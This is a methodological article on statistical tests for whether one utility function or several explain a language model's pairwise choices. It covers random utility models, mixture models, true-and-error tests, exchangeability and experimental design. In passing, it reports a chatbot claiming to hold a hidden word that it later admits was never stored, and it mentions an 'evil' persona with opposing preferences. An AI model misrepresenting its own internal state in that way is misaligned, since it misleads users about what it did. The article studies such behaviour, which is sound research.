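# Testing whether one utility function or several best explain an AI system's choices

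## What it means to explain choices by one utility or by several

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a chooser prefers whichever of two options has the higher number. Economists and psychologists have long fitted such functions to human behaviour by recording what people pick and looking for numbers that would account for the picks. Researchers now do the same with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. But a language model's answers are not perfectly consistent. It may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and over many questions it may pick A over B, B over C and C over A. One utility function plus random error might explain all of this, or there might be several utility functions, with different ones producing different answers. Statisticians have tools for comparing the two explanations, most of them older than language models, but what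 these tools can establish depends a good deal on what "several" means.

### Choice data and utility functions

The choice data to be explained are records of which option the model picked from which set, under which prompt. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed language models 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", two at a time. The prompt asked which state the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and counted how often the model chose each state.

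A utility function can represent preferences exactly only if they are complete (for any two options, the chooser prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). If preferences meet both conditions, each option x can be assigned a number $U(x)$ so that $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. Only the order of the numbers matters at this stage, so for three options, 3, 2, 1 and 300, 5, 1 represent the same preferences.

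Real choosers are rarely fully consistent. Strzalecki (2025) notes in *Stochastic Choice Theory* that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Language models also vary because of how their output is generated. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws a token at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. Answers also shift with the wording of a question and the order of the options. The econometric paper *Dissecting the random component of utility* contains a relevant warning that differences in taste are only one component of the variability a choice model leaves unexplained, and that the size of the random part is unlikely to stay constant, even within one individual.

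### One utility with noise

A random utility model treats inconsistent choices as probabilistic. Each option has a fixed utility, a random draw is added to each option's utility at every choice, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. Two versions are common in this literature.

In the logit model the draws are independent and all come from one particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel. The probability of picking i over j is then

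$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{e^{u_i}+e^{u_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

For pairs of options, statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Only the difference between utilities enters the formula, so adding 10 to every utility doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the utilities as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Analysts usually fix that constant by making the utilities sum to zero.

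In the Thurstonian model, which Mazeika and colleagues used, the utility of each option i follows a normal distribution with its own mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$:

$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi(z_{ij}), \qquad z_{ij} = \frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ stands for the share of a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 that lies below $z$.

Suppose a parrot has utility 2, a bicycle 1 and an umbrella 0. Under the logit model, the parrot beats the bicycle 73% of the time, the bicycle beats the umbrella 73% of the time, and the parrot beats the umbrella 88% of the time. The Thurstonian model with all variances equal to 1 gives 76%, 76% and 92%. If the parrot's standard deviation is raised to 4, as if its appeal varied widely each time the system was asked, the parrot beats the bicycle 60% of the time and the umbrella 69% of the time, while the bicycle still beats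 the umbrella 76% of the time.

That last case breaks strong stochastic transitivity, the rule that if A beats B and B beats C each at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The rule holds when every option has the same noise. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) treated violations of it as evidence against any single noisy ordering. They attribute the rule to all random utility models, which is right under their definition (independent noise with one common distribution) but wrong for a Thurstonian model with unequal variances. Under either formula, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time, so majority preferences follow one order and cannot form a cycle.

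*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that a language model's rule for drawing tokens is exactly a logit random utility model, so the logit formula need not be assumed. The utilities are the language model's scores for the tokens, and the temperature is the scale of the noise. Within one prompt, this result holds by construction, because some set of utilities fits any distribution over the next token. Experiments have to test whether the same utilities still fit when an option appears in a different pair or the prompt is reworded. In the paper's tests on investment portfolios, the models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but adding a clearly inferior third asset could change how strongly a model preferred one of the original two.

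The noise in a fitted utility model is also distinct from the sampling temperature, as *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) makes explicit. At temperature zero, a language model gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. A utility function fitted across hundreds of prompts may still need a large noise term, because the answers depend on things the function leaves out.

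### Four meanings of "several utilities"

At least four claims go under this name, and evidence for one of them need not be evidence for another.

**Redrawn utilities.** The chooser draws a new utility function for every choice. If class $h$ comes up with probability $w_h$, the choice probability is an average of logits:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sum_h w_h \, \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i^{(h)}-u_j^{(h)})}}.$$

These unobserved groups of choices are latent classes. Chawla and colleagues fitted a latent class model in which each class also has some chance of giving a coin-flip answer. Unlike one noisy utility, such a mixture can produce majority cycles. Take three equally likely orderings: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Then A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and C beats A two times in three. Chawla and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which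 had to choose whom a runaway car should hit. It picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But a mixture need not produce cycles, and if there are only two options, the choices can never reveal a mixture.

Ordinary sampling can produce something like a redraw. Models that reason in writing before they answer sample that text at random, so the overall probability of an answer is an average over many possible trains of thought, each with its own final scores. Those scores may or may not amount to a few coherent orderings.

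With **persistent utilities**, the model draws a utility at the start of each context (one conversation, from first prompt to last answer) and keeps it throughout. This predicts that answers to different questions will be correlated across contexts, whereas one noisy utility with independent errors predicts no such correlation. Suppose that in half of all contexts the model favours parrots over bicycles and tea over coffee, each with probability 0.9, and in the other half it favours the opposite. Across all contexts, it chooses each option 50% of the time (the marginal choice probability), as an indifferent chooser would. But its two answers match (parrot with tea, or bicycle with coffee) in 82% of contexts, which is calculated from the joint choice probabilities, compared with 50% for an indifferent chooser. An analyst who asks only one question per context sees only the marginal probabilities,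 and so cannot tell persistent utilities from utilities redrawn for each question.

With **conditional utilities**, the utility function changes with something the analyst can see, such as a prompt that assigns the model a persona. This allows preferences to reverse. For example, the model might pick A over B 73% of the time under one prompt and 27% under another. A change in noise alone can't explain such a reversal, because it moves a logit probability towards or away from 50% but never across it.

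A reversal in a model's choices may not mean that it has several utilities. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models book hotel rooms for a user. The models' implied willingness to pay rose when they were told that the user was on a business trip at the company's expense, and fell when they were told that the user was a student on a budget. Two utilities could explain this difference, but the single aim of pleasing this particular user would also predict it, once the analyst counts the user's circumstances as part of the option.

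**Combined utilities.** Each choice depends on several utilities at once. Economists use such models for a person with a patient self and an impulsive one, and for couples who bargain over a household budget. If the combination is a weighted sum with fixed weights, $w u_1 + (1-w) u_2$, it is itself a utility function, and no amount of choice data can separate the parts. The model's predictions differ from those of a single utility only when the weights change. For example, a couple might buy different things after one spouse's share of the income rises, even if prices and total income stay the same. A single household utility can't explain that change. With a weighted sum, the combined utility can only move along the line between $u_1$ and $u_2$, whereas a conditional utility can change into any other utility.

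### The choice of unit

It is less obvious who the chooser is with a language model than in a survey of people. The chooser could be a call (one request and its answer), a context, a persona, or the trained model, the fixed set of weights that produces all the others. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which of these entities, if any, is a candidate for having a mind, and they argue for the single conversation and for two views that involve personas. *The Artificial Self* treats the instance, the model and the persona as equally coherent places to draw the boundary. An analyst can fit a utility function without resolving this, but has to pick a unit, and the question being tested depends on which unit they pick.

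*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate utilities to the task choices that a model made as its default assistant and under other personas, including an "evil" one. The evil persona's utilities correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.146). This is a clear case of several utilities if the trained model is the chooser. We could instead treat each persona as a chooser with its own utility, which leaves open whether the evil persona's choices are consistent with one another. This second reading is natural on the view that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, favours, in which a language model resembles an actor or author with a vast repertoire of characters, including the assistant.

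Reusens and colleagues went to the other extreme. They fitted one logit model per language model and prompt configuration and treated all variation within each configuration as sampling noise. They therefore considered a mixed logit, in which utilities vary across choosers, "not conceptually warranted". This treats each configuration as a single chooser, an assumption they did not test with their data. Attributing the variation to sampling noise also fits poorly with their main experiments, which they ran at temperature zero. Little sampling noise remains at that setting, so most of the unexplained variation must come from elsewhere, such as interactions between room features that a linear utility ignores.

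A single call to a model cannot show whether one utility function or several best explain its choices, because some utility function fits any one choice. The comparison requires many calls, and the mathematics does not determine whether the choices come from one agent or many. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) uses the same kind of mixture to represent the preferences of many human users, each with their own utility function, while Chawla and colleagues use it to represent classes within one model's answers.

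### Likelihood and overfitting

To compare two accounts of the same data, analysts start with the likelihood, which is the probability that a fitted model gives to the choices actually made. They use its logarithm because the logarithms for independent choices add up. Suppose a language model picks the parrot over the bicycle 7 of the 10 times it is asked. The logit example above gave that choice a probability of 0.731, so the log-likelihood is $7\ln 0.731 + 3\ln 0.269 \approx -6.13$. A model of pure indifference gets −6.93, and the best possible value is −6.11, at a probability of 0.70. Fitting a utility function means finding the utilities that bring this sum, taken over all the pairs, as close to zero as possible.

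A mixture with all its weight on one class is the single-utility model, so the mixture's best log-likelihood is always at least as high. It also has far more parameters. For 50 options, a single logit has 49 free utilities. The largest mixture that Chawla and colleagues allowed, with five classes and a coin-flip rate in each, has 245 utilities, 5 rates and 4 free weights. Some of those 254 parameters will overfit by matching accidents of the sample, such as an option chosen 7 times out of 10 that would have been chosen 5 times in another sample. The usual remedies are to penalise a model for its parameters or to score it on choices held back from the fitting, and Chawla and colleagues did the latter. Neither remedy helps against a regularity that has nothing to do with preference. If the AI system tends to choose whichever option comes first, it will do so in the held-back choices too, and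 an extra class may improve the score by describing that tendency.

### Descriptions and mechanisms

Even a comparison without these faults is still between descriptions of behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one utility function to each of seven language models in each of four domains, and the functions predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. But in behavioural experiments with the same rankings, it found a gap between the fitted utilities and what the models did.

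A better-fitting mixture is likewise not, on its own, evidence of separate parts inside the system. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe, a linear formula that reads utilities off a model's internal activity, on the assistant persona alone. Its predictions correlated weakly (+0.243) with the evil persona's utilities, even though the two personas' utilities were negatively correlated with each other. Pushing the model's activity along the same internal direction also changed the choices of all six personas tested. Utilities that look opposed in the choice data thus seem to share some internal mechanisms.

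Chawla and colleagues describe a "parliament of thoughts", but a footnote clarifies that they mean only that models behave as if they had several orderings. Their factual questions show why this caveat is needed. When DeepSeek-R1 14B compared the populations of 50 American cities, the fit needed about three classes. Two of them ranked Denver third, and the largest class ranked it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and it is clearly not a conflict of values. Choices alone can't distinguish such confusion from a conflict of values in the moral dilemmas, so they suggest also examining the models' reasoning traces or internal activations.

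## Collecting choices that can tell one utility from several

Whether choice data can separate one utility from several depends on how the analyst asked the questions, especially on whether several answers come from the same context. In the parrot and tea example, an indifferent chooser and a model with two opposed classes (parrots with tea, or bicycles with coffee) both choose each option half the time, but they give different pairs of answers.

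| Answers in one context | One indifferent chooser | Two opposed classes, 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Parrot, tea | 25% | 41% |
| Parrot, coffee | 25% | 9% |
| Bicycle, tea | 25% | 9% |
| Bicycle, coffee | 25% | 41% |

The 41% is $0.5 \times 0.9^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2$. If each question is asked in a fresh context, ten thousand more calls would only estimate the 50% marginals more precisely. Pairing answers from different contexts doesn't help, because each of the four possible pairs then occurs 25% of the time for both choosers.

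If both questions are asked in the same context, quite small samples can be enough. With an error rate of $e$, the correlation between the two answers is $(1-2e)^2$. At an error rate of 10%, the correlation is 0.64, and about 40 contexts give a 90% chance of rejecting independence at the 1% level. The number of contexts needed rises steeply with the error rate, to roughly 600 at 30% and over 9,000 at 40%.

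Marginals are more informative when the questions overlap, as with the runaway-car choices that formed a majority cycle, but they can still fail to distinguish very different patterns of choice. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, the psychologist Birnbaum (2011) imagines two people who each compare A with B, B with C and A with C 100 times. The first person's choices follow a consistent ranking each time, but switch among three different rankings. The second person's choices form a cycle every time, 66 times in one direction and 34 in the other. The two people's marginals are almost identical, and both sets satisfy the triangle inequalities, the conditions that a mixture of orderings imposes on marginals.

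### The dispute over independence

Birnbaum was replying to *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011), which presents a model that redraws a person's utilities, and so their preference ordering, for each choice. The model has no error term, so all the variation comes from changing preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object to the alternative, a fixed preference plus error, because people often choose an option close to half the time. A fixed preference would need error rates near 50% to fit those choices, and they argue that such a theory explains little.

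In their example, a student offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. Her choices form the two-in-three cycle that a mixture of three equally likely orderings produces. She always picks the place nearer to her classroom, and she teaches in a different building each day. Her ranking is sensible each day, and the cycle comes from pooling her choices across days.

The student asks only one question per meeting, so he sees only the marginal frequencies of the answers. If he asked all three at one meeting, he would get a consistent ranking every time, because the adviser stays in one building all day. If she drew a new ranking for each question, a third of the meetings would produce a cycle. Birnbaum's true-and-error model describes the first kind of chooser. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed within a block of trials but may change between blocks,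 and that the person's responses contain independent errors.

Suppose that a block contains the same choice twice, between a safe gamble S and a risky gamble R. Let $p$ be the probability that the person truly prefers S in that block and $e$ the error rate, which must be below one half. A prime marks the second answer:

$$P(SS') = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$
$$P(RR') = (1-p)(1-e)^2 + p\,e^2$$
$$P(SR') = P(RS') = e(1-e)$$

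Under the true-and-error model, someone can answer S twice by preferring S and making no errors, or by preferring R and making two. If the two answers were independent, $P(SS')$ would equal $P(S)P(S')$. Under the model it is larger by $p(1-p)(1-2e)^2$, so the answers are independent only if the true preference never varies ($p$ is 0 or 1). Repeating a question therefore directly tests whether the choices come from one noisy preference or several.

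Birnbaum applied both models to 327 people who had answered ten such questions twice. On one question, 181 people chose the safe gamble both times, 75 chose the risky one both times, and 71 switched. The switches give $2e(1-e) = 71/327$, so $e$ is about 0.12, and $p$ is then 0.72. Under independence, only about 143 people would choose the safe gamble twice. The independence model failed on all ten questions, with chi-square values of at least 76.75 against a critical value of 6.63, while the true-and-error model passed on all ten.

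This result supports the true-and-error model less than it seems to. Differences among the 327 people make the pooled answers dependent even if no one ever changes their mind. The test is also easy for the true-and-error model to pass. The four frequencies have three degrees of freedom. Estimating $p$ and $e$ uses two, and the third mostly checks whether the two kinds of switch are equally common (there were 31 of one and 40 of the other).

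So the evidence within individuals matters more. Regenwetter and colleagues asked 18 people to choose between each pair of gambles 20 times. Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 answered less consistently the further apart the repetitions were, as if their preferences had drifted. In a follow-up, *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples* (Birnbaum, 2012), he shuffled each question's answers across repetitions thousands of times to see what independent answers would look like. Eight of the 18 people deviated significantly from independence on at least one of two measures.

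Regenwetter's side answered in *Reply* (Cha, Choi and colleagues, 2013). They argued that the statistical test assumes independence but the model does not, since the triangle inequalities don't involve time or repeated trials. They also ran a different test, which counts how often a person changes their answer from one repetition of a question to the next. It rejected independence in about 3% of 540 cases, no more than chance would produce. They also objected that the false-alarm rates of Birnbaum's tests were unknown, and that no participant failed those tests on all three sets of gambles in the experiment.

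The complaint about false alarms is weak. In the critics' own simulations, tests with a nominal rate of 5% had actual rates between 4.2% and 6.4%, a difference too small to raise the number of deviant participants from one or two to eight. The failure to replicate across gambles is a better objection, because the three sets were interleaved and a person who was drifting should have drifted on all of them. But the switch-counting test provides little evidence about persistent utilities. It examines one question at a time, so it cannot detect a link between answers to different questions, and with 20 evenly split answers it gives a positive result only when there are fewer than about 5 switches or more than about 14.

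Whoever is right about these 18 people, researchers can't recover the mixture from marginals alone, though they sometimes can from joint data. Birnbaum invented a set of 200 repetitions whose marginals satisfy the triangle inequalities. A model that assumes independence fits the response patterns badly (chi-square 26.7 on 4 degrees of freedom). A true-and-error mixture of 66% cyclical preferences and 34% the ordering A, C, B fits almost perfectly (chi-square 0.1 on 3 degrees of freedom), and he could find no mixture of orderings alone that fit nearly as well.

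### What a language model carries from one answer to the next

Part of the dispute between Birnbaum and Regenwetter over independence doesn't arise for a language model. Its answers in fresh contexts are independent, provided that the company doesn't change the model during the experiment. This is because a standard model computes its scores for the next token from fixed weights and the text so far. The software may store intermediate results to save time, but the text determines those too. However, using fresh contexts is also the design that reveals the least.

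Within a context, then, a class can persist only through text. That text may be visible, like earlier answers and explanations, or hidden, like reasoning that stays in the model's input but isn't shown to the user. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) includes a transcript in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word, rejected the guess "A", and, when pressed, admitted that no word was stored anywhere. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tests for a stored choice with a number-guessing game. If a model has settled on one number and answers truthfully, its probabilities of saying yes to each possible number should add up to one. Any other total rules out such a stored number, but a total of one doesn't prove that the model has stored a number.

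So when answers within a context hang together, the model may simply be staying consistent with what it has already written. Imagine a chooser with no classes at all, which gives its first answer at random and then stays on the same side as its last answer 82% of the time. On the parrot and tea questions it produces 41, 9, 9 and 41%, exactly like the two opposed classes. A third question that divides the classes in the same way separates them:

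| Three answers in one context | Class drawn at the start | Follows its last answer |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same side | 73% | 67% |
| One change of side | 18% | 30% |
| Two changes of side | 9% | 3% |

If a class is drawn at the start, an odd answer is equally likely to come first, second or third. The imitator rarely has its odd answer in the middle, because that requires switching sides twice. Statisticians call a sequence exchangeable if reordering its answers never changes their joint probability. De Finetti's theorem states that an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely has the same probabilities as one generated by drawing a hidden parameter once and then drawing every answer independently given that parameter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the theorem to language models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They also point out that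 whole sequences, which are joint data, can identify the distribution of the hidden parameter, while one-step predictions, which are marginal data, cannot.

The theorem doesn't show that anything hidden exists. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one white ball, and each ball drawn is put back with another of the same colour. Each draw makes its colour more likely next time, so the probabilities depend only on the starting balls and the past draws. Yet the sequence is exchangeable, and its probabilities match those of flipping a coin whose bias was drawn at the start, uniformly between 0 and 1. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also produce such sequences without a hidden variable drawn at the start. Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a randomly drawn hidden process.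 A perfectly trained network of this kind predicts by averaging over the possible processes, weighted by how well each fits the text so far. When it generates long sequences without a prompt, the token frequencies settle on different values in different runs, and the spread of those values recovers the original distribution.

If a language model's answers are exchangeable, "it drew a utility at the start" and "it follows its own earlier answers" describe the same probabilities, so choice data can't favour either description. A mixture model is then a fair summary. The urn also shows that the hidden parameter may vary continuously, so exchangeability isn't evidence for a small number of classes. The theorem concerns answers of the same kind, such as answers to many paraphrases of one question, so an analyst can't apply it directly to a question about parrots followed by one about tea.

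If the answers aren't exchangeable, a class drawn once and kept can't fully explain them. One sign of this is drift in how often the model picks each option. Under exchangeability, a model that picks the parrot 50% of the time on the first question should also pick it 50% of the time, averaged over contexts, on the twentieth paraphrase. Falck and colleagues tested a condition of this sort on synthetic data and found violations in models of the time, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, with drift in the longer sequences. Those models are now old, and the task didn't involve preferences, but the same check applies directly to preference questions.

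### Replaced answers and shuffled questions

An experimenter can also change the model's earlier answers. Editing a person's questionnaire halfway through doesn't change their preferences, but in a language model a class persists from one answer to the next only through the text. Replacing an earlier answer therefore directly measures how much later answers depend on it. If the model reasoned before answering, flipping the answer while keeping the reasoning shows whether the class persists through the answer or the reasoning.

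Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, ran the basic version on 22 openly available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each conversation asked two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is mainly a hobby. Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" as the model's first answer and measured how this changed the log-odds of a "Yes" to the second question, over 3,600 question pairs.

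The inserted answer changed the next one in every model, but the direction of the change varied widely. When the prompt described a survey respondent, an inserted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in all pairs of questions for one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, but in only 12% of pairs for another, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Changing the prompt to describe a helpful assistant raised that 12% to 81%. Such a reversal in how the same two questions relate is hard to reconcile with a stable set of preferences.

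Armstrong also found a single direction in each model's internal activity, shared by questions about foods, animals, activities and social groups, that accounted for most of the effect. Removing it left at most 17% of the effect. The removal also shifted some models' answers to questions asked on their own, so the direction seems to partly reflect a general tendency to answer yes or no. An analyst who found such correlations in ordinary choice data might easily mistake them for latent classes.

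These were judgements rather than preferences, and the answers were single words. Armstrong lists the use of inserted answers as a limitation, since generated ones might work differently. Identical text has the same effect whether it is inserted or generated, because the model's computation is the same. The main concern is that an inserted answer may be one the model would almost never give. In about two thirds of the test pairs for the instruction-tuned models, the model gave its own answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone, so the models would hardly ever give the opposite answer to many of these questions themselves.

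The questions can be shuffled without being rewritten. If a class drawn at the start fully explains the answers, the probability of any combination of answers is the same in every order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, used a weaker condition from research on human surveys, under which the total probability of matching answers (yes-yes or no-no) is the same in both orders. Kang cautions that a model whose answers are saturated, meaning it says yes to both questions nearly every time in either order, will pass whatever its answers depend on.

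Average scores are a poor substitute for this check. *CAPE* (2025) gave several models personality questionnaires with the questions in random order, grouped by trait, and in rotation. The profiles of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo barely changed, while those of Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B shifted considerably, especially when questions on one trait came together. Such shifts are evidence that answers depend on one another. But answers can also be strongly linked while their averages stay the same, as in the parrot and tea table, so a stable profile isn't evidence of independence. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-Instruct answered some individual questions differently when they recurred across 100 conversations, more often when the conversation stayed on one topic.

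### A workable design

*QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to language models, offers three formats: each question in a new context, all questions one after another in the same context, or all of them in a single prompt. An experiment on persistent utilities needs the first format to measure the marginals without influence from earlier answers, and the second to collect the joint data. The single prompt is less useful because the later questions are already in the context when the model answers the first.

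In the sequential part, each context serves as a block. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, recommend asking people each key question twice per session, mixed in random order with other questions, and balancing the positions of the options. With a dozen key questions, for example, each context would contain 24 key answers plus fillers, and the analyst would draw a new order for every context. Birnbaum and Wan model preferences that drift between sessions. The comparable risk in a language model is drift within a long context, so it helps to put one copy of each question in each half, because comparing the halves will reveal that drift.

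Regenwetter's group used fillers to make people forget their earlier choices, but this doesn't work for a language model, because its earlier answers remain in its input word for word. If a question is repeated exactly, the model may copy its earlier answer, which makes the error rate look too low. The second copy should therefore use a different paraphrase and the opposite option order. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) used both variations as reliability checks, with GPT-5 drafting the paraphrases and two researchers correcting them. Swapping the options also protects the joint data. If the parrot is sometimes option A and sometimes B, independently of tea's position, a habit of repeating the last letter can't create a link between choosing parrots and choosing tea. Position bias then appears as an imbalance between the two kinds of switch, which the true-and-error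 test can detect.

An analyst can also copy a conversation with a language model many times at a chosen point and put one question to each copy, which is impossible with people. The copies share all the earlier text but never see one another's answers, so their errors are independent given that text, as the true-and-error model requires. If different opening conversations lead to different but internally consistent sets of answers, the class depends on the opening, and the analyst can read the openings to see how. If every copy starts from the same fixed prompt, the class cannot vary between copies, so any remaining inconsistency must come from the individual answers.

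If the provider reveals token probabilities, the analyst should record them for every answer. For a model that answers without reasoning first, three readings give the full parrot and tea table: the probability of the parrot, the probability of tea after "parrot", and the probability of tea after "bicycle". Three more give the table for the reverse order. The number of readings roughly doubles with each extra question, so five questions take 31 per order, far fewer than the hundreds of samples that noisy classes require. A reasoning model's probabilities at the final answer depend on the reasoning in that run, so the analyst has to run the whole context repeatedly.

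Each record should include its context, the question's place in the sequence, the paraphrase used, the option order and the full preceding text, including any reasoning the provider discloses. Significance tests should treat the context as the unit of sampling. Two hundred contexts with 24 answers each provide only 200 independent observations for detecting a possible class. An analyst who treats all 4,800 answers as independent will be far too likely to conclude that there are several utilities.

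## Fitting a single utility as the baseline

To argue that several utility functions explain an AI system's choices, an analyst first has to show that a single one fits worse than expected. This requires a good single-utility fit and an estimate of the fit to expect if one utility function did produce the choices. Published studies report many single-utility fits but rarely include that estimate.

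### The standard procedure

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. They asked each question ten times in each order, so covering every pair would have taken about 2.5 million calls for each of their 23 models. Instead, they chose pairs adaptively. They started with a random set in which every outcome appeared equally often, and fitted a mean and a variance to each outcome. Then they asked about a batch of untested pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, refitted, and repeated. For the same number of calls, this gave higher accuracy than picking pairs at random.

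They pooled the answers from the two orders because a model with no preference between two options often picks the same letter in both orders. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were a car and $3,000. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. Pooling the $3,000 answers gives each option 50%, which is what a random utility model predicts for two equally good options. Across a wide range of models, the fits predicted held-out pairs much better with pooling than without.

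Pooling also distorts the percentages. Suppose the better option has an advantage of 1 in log-odds and the first position has an advantage of 3. The model picks the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% of the time when it comes second, which averages to 55%. Without the position bias, the figure would be 73%. The pooled winner is still correct, but anything calculated from the percentages will understate the preference. Averaging the log-odds of the two orders avoids this if the bias is constant.

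Mazeika and colleagues scored each fit by the share of held-out pairs for which it correctly predicted the option chosen more often. Accuracy rose steadily with model scale, and cycles fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models. Later studies found similarly good fits in newer models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, average accuracy ranged from 92.1% for political policies to 98.6% for outcomes about people of different religions, and the lowest accuracy among the 28 fits was 88.9%. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 about all 10,296 pairs of 144 teaching scenarios, ten times each. The fitted utilities correctly predicted the more frequent choice for 92.79% of pairs, and 99.78% of sampled triples had no cycles.

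Autenrieth found so few cycles that some ranking should match far more than the reported 93% of winners. Either the fit fell short of the best ranking or, more likely, many pairs were exact ties. If a model always answers "A", the count is five to five, so the pair can't contribute to a cycle but also has no correct winner to predict.

### Why one prompt can never refute a single utility

When a language model answers with a single token, the software converts its scores $u_i$ into probabilities by the softmax formula, in which $\tau$ is the temperature:

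$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}.$$

The proof by Buchanan and Foster that this rule is a logit random utility model starts by adding independent Gumbel noise $\tau\epsilon_i$ to each score. A Gumbel draw falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Token $i$ wins if every other token's draw $\epsilon_j$ is below $\epsilon_i + (u_i-u_j)/\tau$. For a given $\epsilon_i$, the probability of this is a product of such terms. Averaging over $\epsilon_i$, with the substitution $t = e^{-\epsilon_i}$, gives

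$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty e^{-Kt}\,dt = \frac{1}{K}, \qquad K = \sum_j e^{(u_j-u_i)/\tau},$$

and $1/K$ is the softmax formula again.

A single utility function can fail only when the analyst compares prompts, because within one prompt the utilities $u_i = \tau \ln p_i$ reproduce any set of positive probabilities $p_i$ at temperature $\tau$. If a model chooses "A" over "B" 60% of the time at temperature 1, a utility gap of $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ reproduces that rate exactly, even if the 60% comes from two classes with opposed preferences. The utilities within one prompt also can't form a cycle, because numbers are ordered.

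### Six tests across prompts

Buchanan and Foster compared prompts using 170 investment portfolios, with expected returns of 2 to 18% and standard deviations of 10 to 55%. Twelve models chose between portfolios by answering with one letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the scores directly for the seven open models and relied mostly on repeated answers for the five proprietary ones. They scored each test from 0 to 1.

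| Test | What the model sees | What counts as a pass | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any pair | It answers with one of the two letters | 0.96 or more, except Llama 3.1 8B (0.90) and 70B (0.76) |
| Reflexivity | The same portfolio as A and as B | It picks each letter half the time | Below 0.09 for nine of the twelve |
| Monotonicity | One portfolio with a higher return and less risk | It favours that portfolio | 1.00 for all |
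| Transitivity | Three portfolios, in three separate pairs | Its preferences form no cycle | 0.96 or more, except Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.86) |
| Continuity | A portfolio that improves step by step against a fixed one | Its preference passes through 50% | 1.00 for all |
| Independence | A pair, then the same pair plus an option worse than both | The odds between the first two stay the same | 0.12 to 0.92 |

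The low reflexivity scores come from position bias, which matters mainly when the options are close. In the open models, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was plainly better (0 of 1,260 comparisons). It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios of about equal fitted utility. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' view that a model that favours one letter is usually nearly indifferent between the options. When models reasoned before choosing, the bias grew several-fold in three of the four models tested and changed direction in the fourth.

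The independence failures look more serious. A score of $I$ on this test corresponds to odds that change by a factor of $2/I - 1$, so Gemma 4's 0.12 means a factor of about 15 and GPT-4o's 0.30 a factor of nearly 6. But the score also depends on how decisive a model is. If a model scores its options similarly, its odds can't change much when the menu does. Ranking the seven open models by how strongly their scores respond to utility almost exactly reverses their ranking on independence. Similarly, when Buchanan and Foster trained one model to respond four times as strongly to the same utility, its independence score fell from 0.95 to 0.50. For the proprietary models, sampling error also lowers the score, because any random difference between two estimated odds counts as a violation.

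These failures count against a fixed logit utility, but they don't favour a mixture. If no class would ever pick the inferior third portfolio, adding it changes no choices, so the odds between the other two stay the same however many classes there are. Something about the longer menu must be changing the answers.

Buchanan and Foster also estimated each model's attitude to risk. They assumed that a portfolio with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent, has utility

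$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2),$$

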